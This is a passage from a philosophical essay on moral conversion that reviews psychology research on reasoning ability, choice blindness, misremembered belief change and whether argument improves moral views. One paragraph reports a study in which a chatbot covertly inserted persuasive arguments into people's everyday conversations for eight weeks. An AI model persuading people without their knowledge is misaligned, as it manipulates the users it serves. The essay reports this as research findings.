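But she could also conclude that the principle is false as it stands, because it requires torture and torture is wrong. Her skill at logic lets her see that she cannot keep both the principle and her objection to torture, but it does not settle which to give up. That depends on which she is surer of. So reasoning ability would lead to extreme conclusions mainly in people who trust general principles more than their reactions to particular cases. Such people may be common among philosophers and ideologues but rare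 in fields such as accounting.

Inconsistency also keeps people from reaching good conclusions. One of Goetz's examples is the American belief that all people are equal, which coexisted with slavery for generations. Someone who applied that belief consistently in 1790 would have rejected slavery, and she would have been right, even though her views would have alarmed her neighbours. Goetz gives examples rather than data, so we can't learn from his essay how often following an idea to its conclusion leads to error. But he does explain how reasoning ability could lead to drastic change without making anyone worse at reasoning. His account also fits people who join a movement because they take its stated principles more seriously than its older members do. However, Gambetta and Hertog's explanation of the engineers, that they already liked clear answers and order, fits those cases at least as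 well.

### Moral philosophers

Professional philosophers are a better test of skill in moral reasoning than people who do well on numeracy problems, because they have practised it for years. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave philosophers, other academics and people outside universities familiar moral puzzles in varying orders. In one puzzle, a person can save five people from a runaway railway car by turning it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the person can save the five by pushing someone in front of the car. People who consider the pushing case first usually judge turning the car more harshly.

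The order of the cases has no bearing on whether either act is wrong, but it affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. Near the end of the experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The number of philosophers who endorsed these principles depended substantially on the order in which they had seen the cases. Some had probably chosen a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given. If so, they were using their training to justify judgements that the order of the cases had helped to produce.

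To test whether philosophers had simply answered too quickly, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. They also added a well-known problem about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. People tend to prefer a programme that will save 200 for certain over a gamble on saving everyone, but they tend to prefer the gamble if the same programme is described as letting 400 die. Philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics to the wording or the order of the cases, and it did not help to wait, to have a settled opinion beforehand or to claim expertise on the issue.

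Later research is slightly more favourable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists also showed some of the biases, but in some cases they had a slight advantage over the laypeople. This lends modest support to the expertise defence, the claim that findings about ordinary people's unreliable intuitions do not apply to trained philosophers.

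Defenders of expertise could also argue that a philosopher's skill may lie in building and criticising arguments over months, while a questionnaire mostly measures first reactions. This is a fair objection, but it applies less well to the philosophers' endorsement of general principles, since principles are what they work on. However, none of these experiments shows a drastic change. A philosopher whose verdict on a railway puzzle depends on what she read a minute earlier is wavering, like the people who changed their answers within a week.

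Two surveys run by David Bourget and David Chalmers for the website PhilPapers give some idea of how philosophers' views change over a longer period. The share who accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, rose from 56 per cent in 2009 to 62 per cent in 2020. Support for turning the railway car onto the side track fell from 68 to 63 per cent. Support for virtue ethics appears to have doubled, from 18 to 37 per cent, but respondents in 2020 could choose more than one answer, so much of that increase may not be real.

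The second survey also went to a larger and broader group of philosophers, which could account for some of the smaller differences. Even if the same departments had answered both times, overall percentages could not show how many individuals changed their minds, as was also true for interracial marriage.

The surveys are better evidence about error. In 2009, when most respondents gave a single answer, 26 per cent favoured deontology, which judges acts mainly by duties and rules; 24 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges them by their results; and 18 per cent favoured virtue ethics. If one of these three theories is right and the others are wrong, at most about a quarter of philosophers had picked it. Training evidently does not lead most philosophers to the truth about moral theory, unless the truth lies in another view or a combination. But the surveys did not compare philosophers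 with anyone else, and laypeople might do worse.

### How much protection does ability give?

The evidence best supports the weakest of the three meanings of "fails to protect", that ability protects people from error only partly. More numerate people usually read the table more accurately, including on political topics, and more reflective people are better at rejecting theories that the evidence contradicts. They still make plenty of mistakes. In Kahan's experiment, a quarter of the most numerate participants got even the skin cream problem wrong.

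The claim that ability gives no protection is much more plausible for myside bias than for error. Stagnaro and colleagues, like Stanovich and West, found that able people were about as partial as everyone else. The experiments on order suggest something similar about trained philosophers' first reactions to moral puzzles, though Horvath and Wiegmann's results are a modest exception.

There is some evidence that reasoning ability makes people more biased about policy news, and it may lead them to more extreme views about economics. This doesn't show that ability makes people wrong more often, because accuracy can improve while bias gets worse, as it did in Kahan's data, and an extreme view can be correct.

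The conclusion that reasoning ability offers partial protection is partly a guess when applied to conversion. Ruth is an actuary and would surely have interpreted the skin-cream table correctly, but she changed her mind about whether murderers deserve to die without needing any figures.

Hardly anyone has measured whether able people convert more or less often than others. The closest evidence is Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's finding that reflection barely predicted who would reverse a judgement about a dilemma, but those reversals took place within weeks. A proper test would measure people's ability first and then follow them for years, and it would need many participants because conversion is rare. If 1 per cent of average reasoners and 0.5 per cent of very able ones converted in a decade, researchers would need more than 4,500 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting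 the difference. To find out whether ability protects against error, they would also have to decide which converts were mistaken.

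## Can people tell from the inside whether they reasoned well?

People can tell to some extent, but not nearly as well as they think. They usually know their main commitments, but they often misremember what they used to believe and cannot reliably say what changed their minds. No experiment can directly test the premise that mistaken moral changes feel like insight, because moral questions have no answer key. But researchers can compare records of what people said or did with what they later say about themselves.

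### Defending an answer one never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to reverse people's answers to moral questions without their knowledge. They asked 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The others rated current disputes, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

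Some of the statements were on a slip of paper, lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and uncovered versions of the statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

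Participants noticed only 47 per cent of the reversals, even counting cases where they said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of them missed at least one. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and all agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Those who noticed a reversal thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected a trick.

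Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. Weak opinions explain some of it, because people noticed reversals more often when they had agreed or disagreed strongly. But participants also missed 31 per cent of reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale, and those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing than the rest.

The participants may still have had real moral views. They saw their own marks on paper, and it is reasonable to trust a written record over a vague memory of one rating among twelve. A person who knows the arguments on both sides of a dispute can also give either set sincerely. Hall and colleagues suggest that the results may reveal an openness to change that is otherwise hard to see.

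The participants offered these arguments as the reasons for their answers, but they had actually given the opposite answers, so the arguments could not have been their reasons. Earlier comparisons found little difference in content or emotion between how people explain their real choices and how they explain swapped ones. So Ruth's fluent explanation of why murderers deserve to die is poor evidence that this reasoning is what convinced her.

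### A false answer a week later

Hall and his co-authors revealed the trick as soon as the interview ended, so they could not test whether the reversed opinions would last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before telling anyone. They recruited 140 people at Lund University for one experiment and 232 for another. A tablet moved two of each person's answers about Swedish politics to the other side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer by pressing a button, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

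The table shows how many of these later ratings were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's original answer:

| | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answer, accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered answer, corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Unaltered answer | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

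Half of the participants had to give reasons for the answers they saw, and the other half only had to read the answers aloud. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who gave reasons moved further towards it. Across the two experiments, they had moved about 30 points on a 100-point scale a few minutes later, compared with about 20 for the others. A week later, the shifts were about 20 and 10 points. People who talked for longer did not move further.

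These differences probably exaggerate the effect, because participants tended to accept alterations to opinions they had been less sure of. Across all altered answers, including those that participants corrected, the average shift after a week was only about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second, and giving reasons made no statistically significant difference. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a false record can shift an opinion for a week than that people persuade themselves of the opinion by giving reasons for it.

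Participants in the second experiment also took a reflection test that included the bat-and-ball problem. Those with higher scores corrected more of the false answers, perhaps because they remembered their original answers better. But the experiment found no clear sign that reflection affected how far people's views moved afterwards. This fits the broader evidence that reasoning ability helps people catch errors but protects them much less once they have a position to defend.

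### Forgetting the old view

People can also change their minds without noticing. *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973). American high school students gave their opinions on thirty social issues, including the busing of children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed about busing met to discuss it. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, persistently argued the other side using prepared arguments.

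The opponents of busing became much more favourable to it, and most of its supporters turned against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers against the earlier questionnaire. Students who had not taken part in the discussion remembered their opinions accurately. But on average, the original supporters recalled having opposed busing, and more strongly than the original opponents recalled opposing it. No student said the discussion had changed their position, and most said it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already thought.

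Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found a milder version of this in students who read about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. The students had rated their opinions on a nine-point scale about two months earlier. In the first experiment, those who read a text against their own view moved 1.8 points towards the other side on average. They recalled their earlier rating as only about 0.4 points from their new one, so they remembered roughly a quarter of the change. A second experiment gave almost the same result. Students who understood or remembered more of the text were no better at remembering their earlier opinions.

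Wolfe and Williams chose spanking because few of the students had children or strong opinions about it. These students may have had little to remember, and a rating from two months ago is easy to forget. But the students in the busing experiment had less time to forget and were discussing a policy that could affect their own schools.

The psychologist Michael Ross plausibly explains this by suggesting that people often work out what they used to believe by starting from what they believe now and asking whether they are likely to have changed. If they assume they are consistent, they will underestimate the change. Ruth cannot make that mistake about capital punishment, because she and her friends remember that she condemned it. But if Ross is right, converts may overestimate how much they have changed. A woman who believes she now understands something she used to miss will expect her old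 view to have been worse, and may remember it as cruder than it was.

### What changed your mind?

Even people who remember a change correctly may be wrong about its cause. Nisbett describes an earlier experiment in which he and Stanley Schachter gave people an inactive pill and told them it would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach, which are also common reactions to electric shocks. People who had taken the pill then tolerated four times as much current as people without this explanation for their symptoms, presumably because they blamed the pill for how they felt. Only 3 of the 12 people interviewed said they had thought the pill was causing their symptoms. One typical answer was that the person had built radios as a teenager and might have got used to shocks.

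When the experimenter explained the theory, participants usually found it interesting and thought that many people probably did reason that way, but that they themselves had not. The psychologist Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson that people in his experiments reacted the same way.

Converts have to explain a much longer process than this, and their new group often teaches them how. The sociologist James Beckford studied Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain in the 1970s and found that they tended to describe their conversions as steady progress through study and effort, which is how their movement says people come to the truth. Evangelical Christians, by contrast, traditionally tell how God suddenly rescued them from sin. Snow and Machalek argue that converts reinterpret their whole past in terms of their new outlook, so their accounts are better evidence of what they believe now than of what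 caused the change.

Ruth says she used to mistake squeamishness for principle. If her prosecutor friends all tell the same story about their own youth, she may have learned it from them. The story could still be true, just as a Jehovah's Witness who reports years of study may really have studied for years. But Ruth would probably tell her story either way, so it is weak evidence of why she changed.

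This also weakens part of the case for premise 3. People who convert in opposite directions say that they finally saw the truth, and the argument for self-distrust relies on these reports as evidence of what conversion feels like. If groups teach their members to talk about seeing the truth, some converts may have felt something else, such as relief or uncertainty, and only later come to describe it as insight. An account is more convincing when it differs from the kind the group would prefer. Miss Lee, for example, admitted that she had felt full of life among Moon's followers before she could agree with their message.

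### Expecting to stay the same

People may misjudge their future selves as well as their past ones. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the previous ten years, and others how much these would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change in the past decade than people ten years younger predicted for the next one. Quoidbach and his co-authors called this the end of history illusion, because people seemed to think they had only just become the person they would remain.

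The difference might not be an illusion, though. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 4 out of 7 and thinks that in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 3 or 5. If she has to predict a single number, 4 is the sensible answer, so she appears to expect no change. Ten years later she will know which way she moved and will report a change of one point. She made no mistake at either time, but a study comparing her two answers would count her as having the illusion.

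The studies also rely on people's memories of themselves a decade ago, which may overstate or understate how much they changed. Quoidbach and his co-authors checked the personality results against a survey that had tested the same adults about ten years apart. The actual changes were close to what people in their own study remembered, and larger than what people predicted. This answers the concern well for personality, but part of the measured change may have been random variation, since people rarely give exactly the same answers twice. The researchers had no similar check for values.

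On most moral questions, people who expect to keep their views will be right. Kiley and Vaisey found that few American adults permanently changed their answers to survey questions over four years. But people like Ruth are wrong. At thirty, she would have been very confident that she would never defend executions. That confidence would not have distinguished her from the many opponents of capital punishment who never change their minds.

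### Seeing bias in other people

In 2002, Emily Pronin and two colleagues described common biases to people and asked how much those biases affected them and others. The participants thought they were less biased than the average American, their classmates or their fellow travellers at an airport. The researchers called this the bias blind spot.

More able people do not seem to have a noticeably smaller blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found the blind spot for many well-known errors of judgement, such as judging a decision by how it turned out. According to Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, people in the 2012 research who scored higher on tests of ability and reflection had larger blind spots. They had little justification for this, because their scores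 were mostly unrelated to how biased they were on actual tasks. A later study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues, which covered social biases such as favouring one's own group, found no connection between the blind spot and verbal ability, and a slightly smaller blind spot among people with higher mathematics scores. Both studies relied on self-reported test scores, so we can't be confident that ability makes the blind spot larger.

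Mandel and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,057 people to test three explanations for the bias blind spot, people's tendency to rate themselves as less biased than others. The first is that people who claim to be less biased are right. The second is that people judge others by how people usually behave, but judge themselves by looking for biased thoughts, and find none because bias rarely appears as a thought. The third is that the wording of the questions partly produces the blind spot. Participants read that people in general show a certain bias, so they rate the average person as biased, but they read nothing about themselves.

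The third explanation received the most support. In the first experiment, participants rated their own bias at 4.20 out of 7 and the average respondent's at 4.73. About three-quarters rated the average respondent above the middle of the scale, as the description invited them to do, but only half rated themselves above it. Their self-ratings also varied more, as Mandel and colleagues had predicted. The greater variation is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants differ from one another but were all rating the same average respondent.

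Even if the wording explains the blind spot, the participants still failed to apply what they had read to themselves. Someone who learns that most people favour their own group has evidence that she does too, unless she has reason to think she is an exception. But the gap was only about half a point, and the participants were far from thinking they had no biases.

People sometimes recognise their own bias and approve of it. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, asked people about factual claims, such as whether God exists and whether people get what they deserve. Participants were more inclined to believe a claim if they thought believing it was morally good, even after allowing for how much evidence they thought they had. In further experiments, participants who reasoned in a morally biased way recognised that moral concerns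 had influenced them and thought they ought to reason that way.

A convert might similarly know that she gives her new friends' claims the benefit of the doubt, and consider this loyalty. She would be right about how she reasoned, and it would take a separate argument to persuade her that it was a problem. However, Cusimano and Lombrozo studied beliefs about facts, so their results may not apply to moral beliefs.

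### The case for taking people at their word

In *Psychological elitism*, Mitchell and Tetlock (2025) argue that scholars are too quick to dismiss people's explanations of their own views. They call experts who claim to see the hidden causes of other people's judgements "psychological elites", and give five reasons not to simply defer to them.

Psychological theories are hard to tell apart. For almost any explanation based on faulty thinking, someone can offer another based on motives, and for every unflattering explanation of a political view there is a flattering one. Experiments seldom settle which is right. Researchers also have no proven method for separating conscious causes from unconscious ones, so they need to show that their indirect guesses are better than a person's own report, not just that the report could be wrong.

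Some scholars go further and say that people hold views against their own interests. Mitchell and Tetlock reply that these scholars have substituted their own idea of what those interests are. Mitchell and Tetlock imagine a member of a racial minority who votes for a Republican opposed to affirmative action because she wants a society that treats everyone the same whatever their race. Calling her vote irrational assumes that she ought to want something else. Scholars can be just as presumptuous about facts. Some researchers call people defensive for rejecting their own results on a test of unconscious bias, even though experts disagree about what the test measures.

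Finally, Mitchell and Tetlock doubt that scientific institutions reliably correct such mistakes. A paper may need to convince only an editor and two reviewers, and many social psychologists share the same political values. If unconscious motives distort ordinary people's reasoning, they presumably distort psychologists' too. Mitchell and Tetlock therefore recommend starting from "epistemic parity", which means giving a person's own explanation and the expert's equal consideration until evidence favours one of them. They accept that evidence often will, and that psychologists can discover things about people that introspection would never reveal.

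Their argument is strong against anyone who claims to know the real reason for Ruth's conversion. A critic who says that she only wanted to please her new friends has no record of what caused it, and could tell an equally unflattering story about Daniel. The argument is much weaker against choice blindness and the busing experiment. The researchers had the participants' original answers, so they did not need a theory of unconscious motives to show that people were wrong about what they had said.

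Nisbett and Wilson's broader claim, that people have little or no direct access to their own thinking, has met similar objections. Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and reanalysed one of Nisbett's experiments to show that participants had some idea of what had influenced them. The critics suggested asking when people know their own reasons rather than whether they ever do. Ruth can surely explain why she set an insurance premium at a certain level, because she followed a procedure and wrote down the steps, but she followed no procedure when she changed her mind about executions.

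Parity would not give Ruth much reassurance, however. If her explanation and her critic's deserve equal consideration, both of them could still be wrong.

### From questionnaires to a way of life

All these experiments deal with single opinions, and a moral outlook that shapes someone's life has far more supporting it. Political loyalties fall somewhere in between. During a Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' answers so that the answers placed them in the opposite political camp. The voters detected at most 22 per cent of the changes, and some then changed how they intended to vote. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly.

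Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried something similar in Argentina. A week before the run-off in the 2015 presidential election, three magicians posing as researchers interviewed 56 people in Buenos Aires. They altered some of the answers, then added up each person's score to suggest that the person agreed with the candidate they opposed. The participants missed 60 per cent of the alterations they were asked to justify, but none of those who supported a candidate switched to the other. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5 per cent of those who saw altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

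The Argentine voters who refused to switch said they had strong feelings against the other party, or that the questions had missed what mattered to them. They could be wrong about particular answers and still know which side they were on. They also felt less confident about the altered answers, even those they did not correct, which Rieznik and colleagues call unconscious detection. But the online program had moved every altered answer close to the middle of the scale, and people tend to be less confident about moderate opinions anyway.

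Changing a mark on a questionnaire could not convince Ruth that she had always supported executions. She has argued for them in public, and she remembers the friends she lost and the books she read. Choice blindness is therefore weak evidence about whether she knows what she believes. The findings about why people hold their views probably apply to her better, since caring deeply about a view does not give a person a record of what caused it, and may even make the cause harder to recover. After years of defending executions, Ruth knows dozens of arguments for them, and the ones that come to mind first may be the ones she has used most often, including some she first heard after she changed her mind.

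## Can argument change moral views, and when is the change an improvement?

Argument can change moral views, but the changes in experiments are usually modest, and argument can lead people into error as well as correct it. A large change is easiest to defend when the new view explains why the old one failed, though people whose views change in opposite directions can sometimes both claim this.

One objection to the argument so far is that conversion can also correct moral mistakes. Someone who holds a mistaken moral view ought to change it, and a person who could never convert would keep every moral mistake she started with. If good arguments move people, then their reasoning is working as it should in some conversions. The arithmetic behind premise 2 supports this objection. When seventy people convert one way and thirty the other, at least thirty end in error, but at least thirty also escape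 from it.

The objection depends on whether arguments change people's minds. Dutilh Novaes (2023), in *Can arguments change minds?*, notes that a good deal of evidence suggests they are not very efficient at it, though philosophers like to think they work. She proposes considering the context in which people encounter an argument as well as its quality.

### A class on eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat and discussed it for fifty minutes. The other did the same with an article by Singer arguing that people should give to charity what they would otherwise spend on luxuries. Singer and Cokelet expected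 the first group to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel did not, because he had found that philosophy professors condemn meat-eating more than other professors do but report eating about as much meat.

About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. Among the 1,032 students who answered, the groups' average ratings differed by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out small snacks. The share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. However, when students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, only 10 per cent of those who used it chose a meatless meal, whichever article they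 had read.

Something other than the argument could have caused the change. Vegetarians led all the discussions about meat, and a third of the students in them watched an optional film with footage from factory farms. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer therefore repeated the lesson with 730 students (*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 2023). They showed the film to only half of the students and used teachers with various diets. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, or 0.43 standard deviations, and the film made no detectable difference. Students became more critical of meat even when their teacher said he or she ate it. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent, though the purchase data cover only 113 students.

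So neither the film nor a vegetarian teacher was necessary. That makes the argument a more likely cause, but nobody compared Rachels's article with a bad argument for the same conclusion. The students may have responded to the article's facts about farms, or to one another. At the end of each class they could pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who did ranged from 5 per cent to 79 per cent across classes. One teacher recalled that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

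In the first experiment, students who read Singer's article against luxury spending were no more critical of such spending than students who read about meat, and they were 0.25 standard deviations less inclined to give it up. They may have resented the argument, or they may have understood better than the other students how much accepting it would require of them.

The changes in behaviour may not last either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment at Occidental College, where economics students heard about meat's effects on the climate and health. The share of their meals that contained meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

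### A counterexample and a list of reasons

Most people agree that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most also think that a surgeon must not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested what happens when people notice the conflict. Some participants judged the surgeon's case after a series of unrelated stories, and others never saw it. Those who judged it then agreed less with the principle, by 0.79 standard deviations immediately afterwards and by 0.59 about six hours later.

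In a second experiment, some participants rated the principle only after the six hours had passed. They too agreed with it less than people who had not read about the surgeon. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had not read the case would have about a 67 per cent chance of agreeing more strongly, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. This result makes it less likely that people changed their ratings just to look consistent.

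Few people returned for the second part of either experiment (67 of 195 in the first and 120 of 373 in the second), so the final samples were small. Those who dropped out had given similar ratings to those who returned, which is somewhat reassuring. Six hours is also a short time, since people often reverse such judgements within a week. And some participants may have agreed with the principle at first without realising that "whatever means" included killing an innocent person. It would be sensible for them to withdraw their agreement once they realised this, but their outlook would have changed only slightly.

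Horne and colleagues' study cannot show whether the participants gave up the right belief. The participants kept their verdict on the surgeon and weakened the principle, but a committed utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on welfare, would say they should have kept the principle and changed the verdict. The result looks like learning, but it also resembles Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that philosophers endorse different principles depending on the order in which they read the cases, which looked like a bias. To tell which it is, we would need to know whether people who consider all the relevant cases reach the same view regardless of the order. These participants had considered only one case.

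Reasons from other people seem to have less effect. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both. The reasons seldom changed anyone's decision. Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, then studied social and political issues with 3,001 participants. The researchers report that in many cases, people who read reasons on both sides and kept their position became more confident that it was the better one.

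These results are compatible with the surgeon experiment, in which Horne and colleagues' participants discovered a conflict between two of their own beliefs without anyone arguing with them. Stanley's participants read someone else's case against an answer they had just committed to. Their resistance may not be very strong, since people asked about similar dilemmas a week apart reverse about one judgement in seven without any new reasons.

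### Learning to distrust an intuition

A university course gives arguments more time to change people's views. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, followed 137 students through a semester of introductory moral philosophy at Princeton and compared them with 62 who were not taking the course. At the start and end, the students rated the morality of issues such as abortion, eating meat and the death penalty on a seven-point scale. They also rated how much each judgement relied on intuition or emotion, and how much on deliberation.

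The philosophy students' views moved 0.26 points further than the other students', and they were more likely to switch sides on an issue. Their views changed most on eating meat and on buying luxuries instead of giving to charity, and hardly at all on abortion. Compared with the other students, they also came to rely more on deliberation (by 0.58 points) and less on intuition (by 0.23), and became more confident (by 0.34).

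Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more, especially if they had relied on it heavily at first. Students who came to deliberate more grew more confident but did not change their views more. Oktar and colleagues conclude that the course changed minds mainly by giving students reasons to doubt their intuitions. They doubt that the students were copying their teacher, who kept his views private, or one another, since the class broadly agreed about meat and luxuries at the start of the semester but was divided by the end.

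But the link between intuition and change was weak. For each point a student's reliance on intuition fell, her view moved only about 0.04 points further. The change of view could also have caused the fall in reliance. A student who decides eating meat is wrong, but still feels that it is fine, will naturally say her judgement no longer rests on her feelings. The researchers tried to influence reliance on intuition directly by having half the philosophy students reflect each week on how intuition can bias people, but this made little difference. They say the exercise may have been ineffective, or the groups too small to reveal an effect.

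Ruth describes a change of this kind when she says that she used to mistake squeamishness for principle. Whether it was an improvement depends on whether her intuition was a good guide. A person can truthfully say she has learned to question her gut feelings whether she has stopped trusting her disgust at interracial marriage, which brings her closer to the truth, or her horror at torture, which takes her further from it.

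### Being moved is not the same as improving

People will follow an argument in either direction. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 Americans and had a chatbot argue against whatever each person thought about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. For other participants, the chatbot slipped its arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks, wherever they fitted naturally. This produced a tiny but statistically significant shift of 0.034 standard deviations. The equivalent change in the vote was about 1 point, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no change. Four in ten of these people never encountered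 the arguments, and the others usually saw only a few sentences at a time. People apparently respond much more to a sustained case they are attending to than to passing remarks, although the researchers measured the larger shift immediately, so it may have faded. The open conversation made supporters of a basic income less favourable and opponents more favourable, so it must have moved many people further from the truth, whichever side is right.

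All these experiments concern single opinions, and argument may matter less when a whole outlook changes. Cottingham claims in *Conversion, Self-discovery and Moral Change* that few of us have ever seen anyone change religious allegiance because of an intellectual argument. He thinks that conversion always involves a change of emotion, which can let people see something they had been hiding from themselves. As a young man, Saul looked after the coats of the people who stoned the Christian martyr Stephen to death. Cottingham conjectures that Saul suppressed his horror and pity for years until he broke down on the road to Damascus. If so, he converted without an argument but for a good reason, since the killing was cruel.

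But emotion can mislead just as easily. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen observes that anger can make a theft look like an act of justice to someone who used to think it immoral. Feeling that one can see at last doesn't show who is right either, because people may feel this when they leave a religion as well as when they join one. The French philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who lost his faith at about eighteen, recalls feeling that he had been liberated and had finally entered "the world of truth". Cottingham calls this a mirror image of religious conversion, because the convert feels that something outside him demands that he change, while Comte-Sponville felt such demands fall away.

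### How could it be rational to accept what looks absurd?

Historians and philosophers of science have faced a version of this problem. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared framework of laws, assumptions and questions, and that occasionally a revolution replaces it. When astronomers accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun, they also came to see a sunrise differently, as the Earth turning rather than the Sun climbing. Kuhn compared such a change to a religious conversion.

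According to van Fraassen, a new view may look "literally absurd" to someone who still holds the old one, and she has no obvious reason to take seriously what she considers absurd. To change her mind at thirty, Ruth would have had to accept that sparing a murderer can wrong his victims, which was nonsense to her given everything she believed.

In science, people can usually tell afterwards whether a change of theory was an improvement, because the new theory can explain why the old one worked as well as it did. An astronomer who thinks the Earth turns, for example, can explain why the Sun seems to cross the sky. Van Fraassen calls the sequence of theories a "royal succession". Faulkner argues that such a change can be rational even if the person making it could not have seen why beforehand. The old and new theories share enough standards of evidence to connect them, but people with limited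 knowledge may miss the connection. He compares conversion to looking at a diagram in mathematics, which can make someone aware of a reason that already existed.

Faulkner thinks a convert can explain her old view without meeting this condition. Paul, for example, could say that sin had blinded him when he was Saul. Faulkner calls this a conversion story, which says that the old outlook was a massive error and explains how the error arose and ended. Saul would have rejected the story because it rests on no standard he accepted. Almost any convert can tell such a story, so telling one is little evidence that she was right to convert.

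Faulkner gives reason a much smaller role when the two outlooks share no such standard. The convert could not have reasoned her way to the new view, cannot justify it afterwards by the standards of the old one, and cannot simply choose to believe it, but she can choose to spend time with it. Faulkner's example is Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow nation when they moved to a reservation. For a Crow warrior, courage had meant planting a special stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat from it. There were no more battles on the reservation, so nobody could be brave in that way. Plenty Coups had dreamed about the chickadee, a bird that learns from others, and he came to see courage in listening and learning what his people had to do to keep their land.

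The philosopher Jonathan Lear calls the attitude behind this "radical hope", a hope for a revival that one cannot yet understand. Faulkner thinks such hope can make it reasonable to take part in a new way of life before one believes in it, much as Pascal advised unbelievers to take holy water and have masses said. Nobody can convert just by deciding to, but a person can take steps that may lead to conversion, as someone who wants to fall asleep can lie down and close her eyes.

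This justifies trying out a view, but not the beliefs that result. Faulkner himself says the process is not rational, and he cites evidence that social pressure changes what people privately think. Elmer, the factory worker who wanted to be an inventor, was unhappy and hoped for a better life, so on Faulkner's account he may have had a good reason to visit Miss Lee's group. An unhappy man could have the same kind of reason to attend the meetings of a racist movement. We need some other way to tell whether either man ended up with a better view.

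### MacIntyre's test

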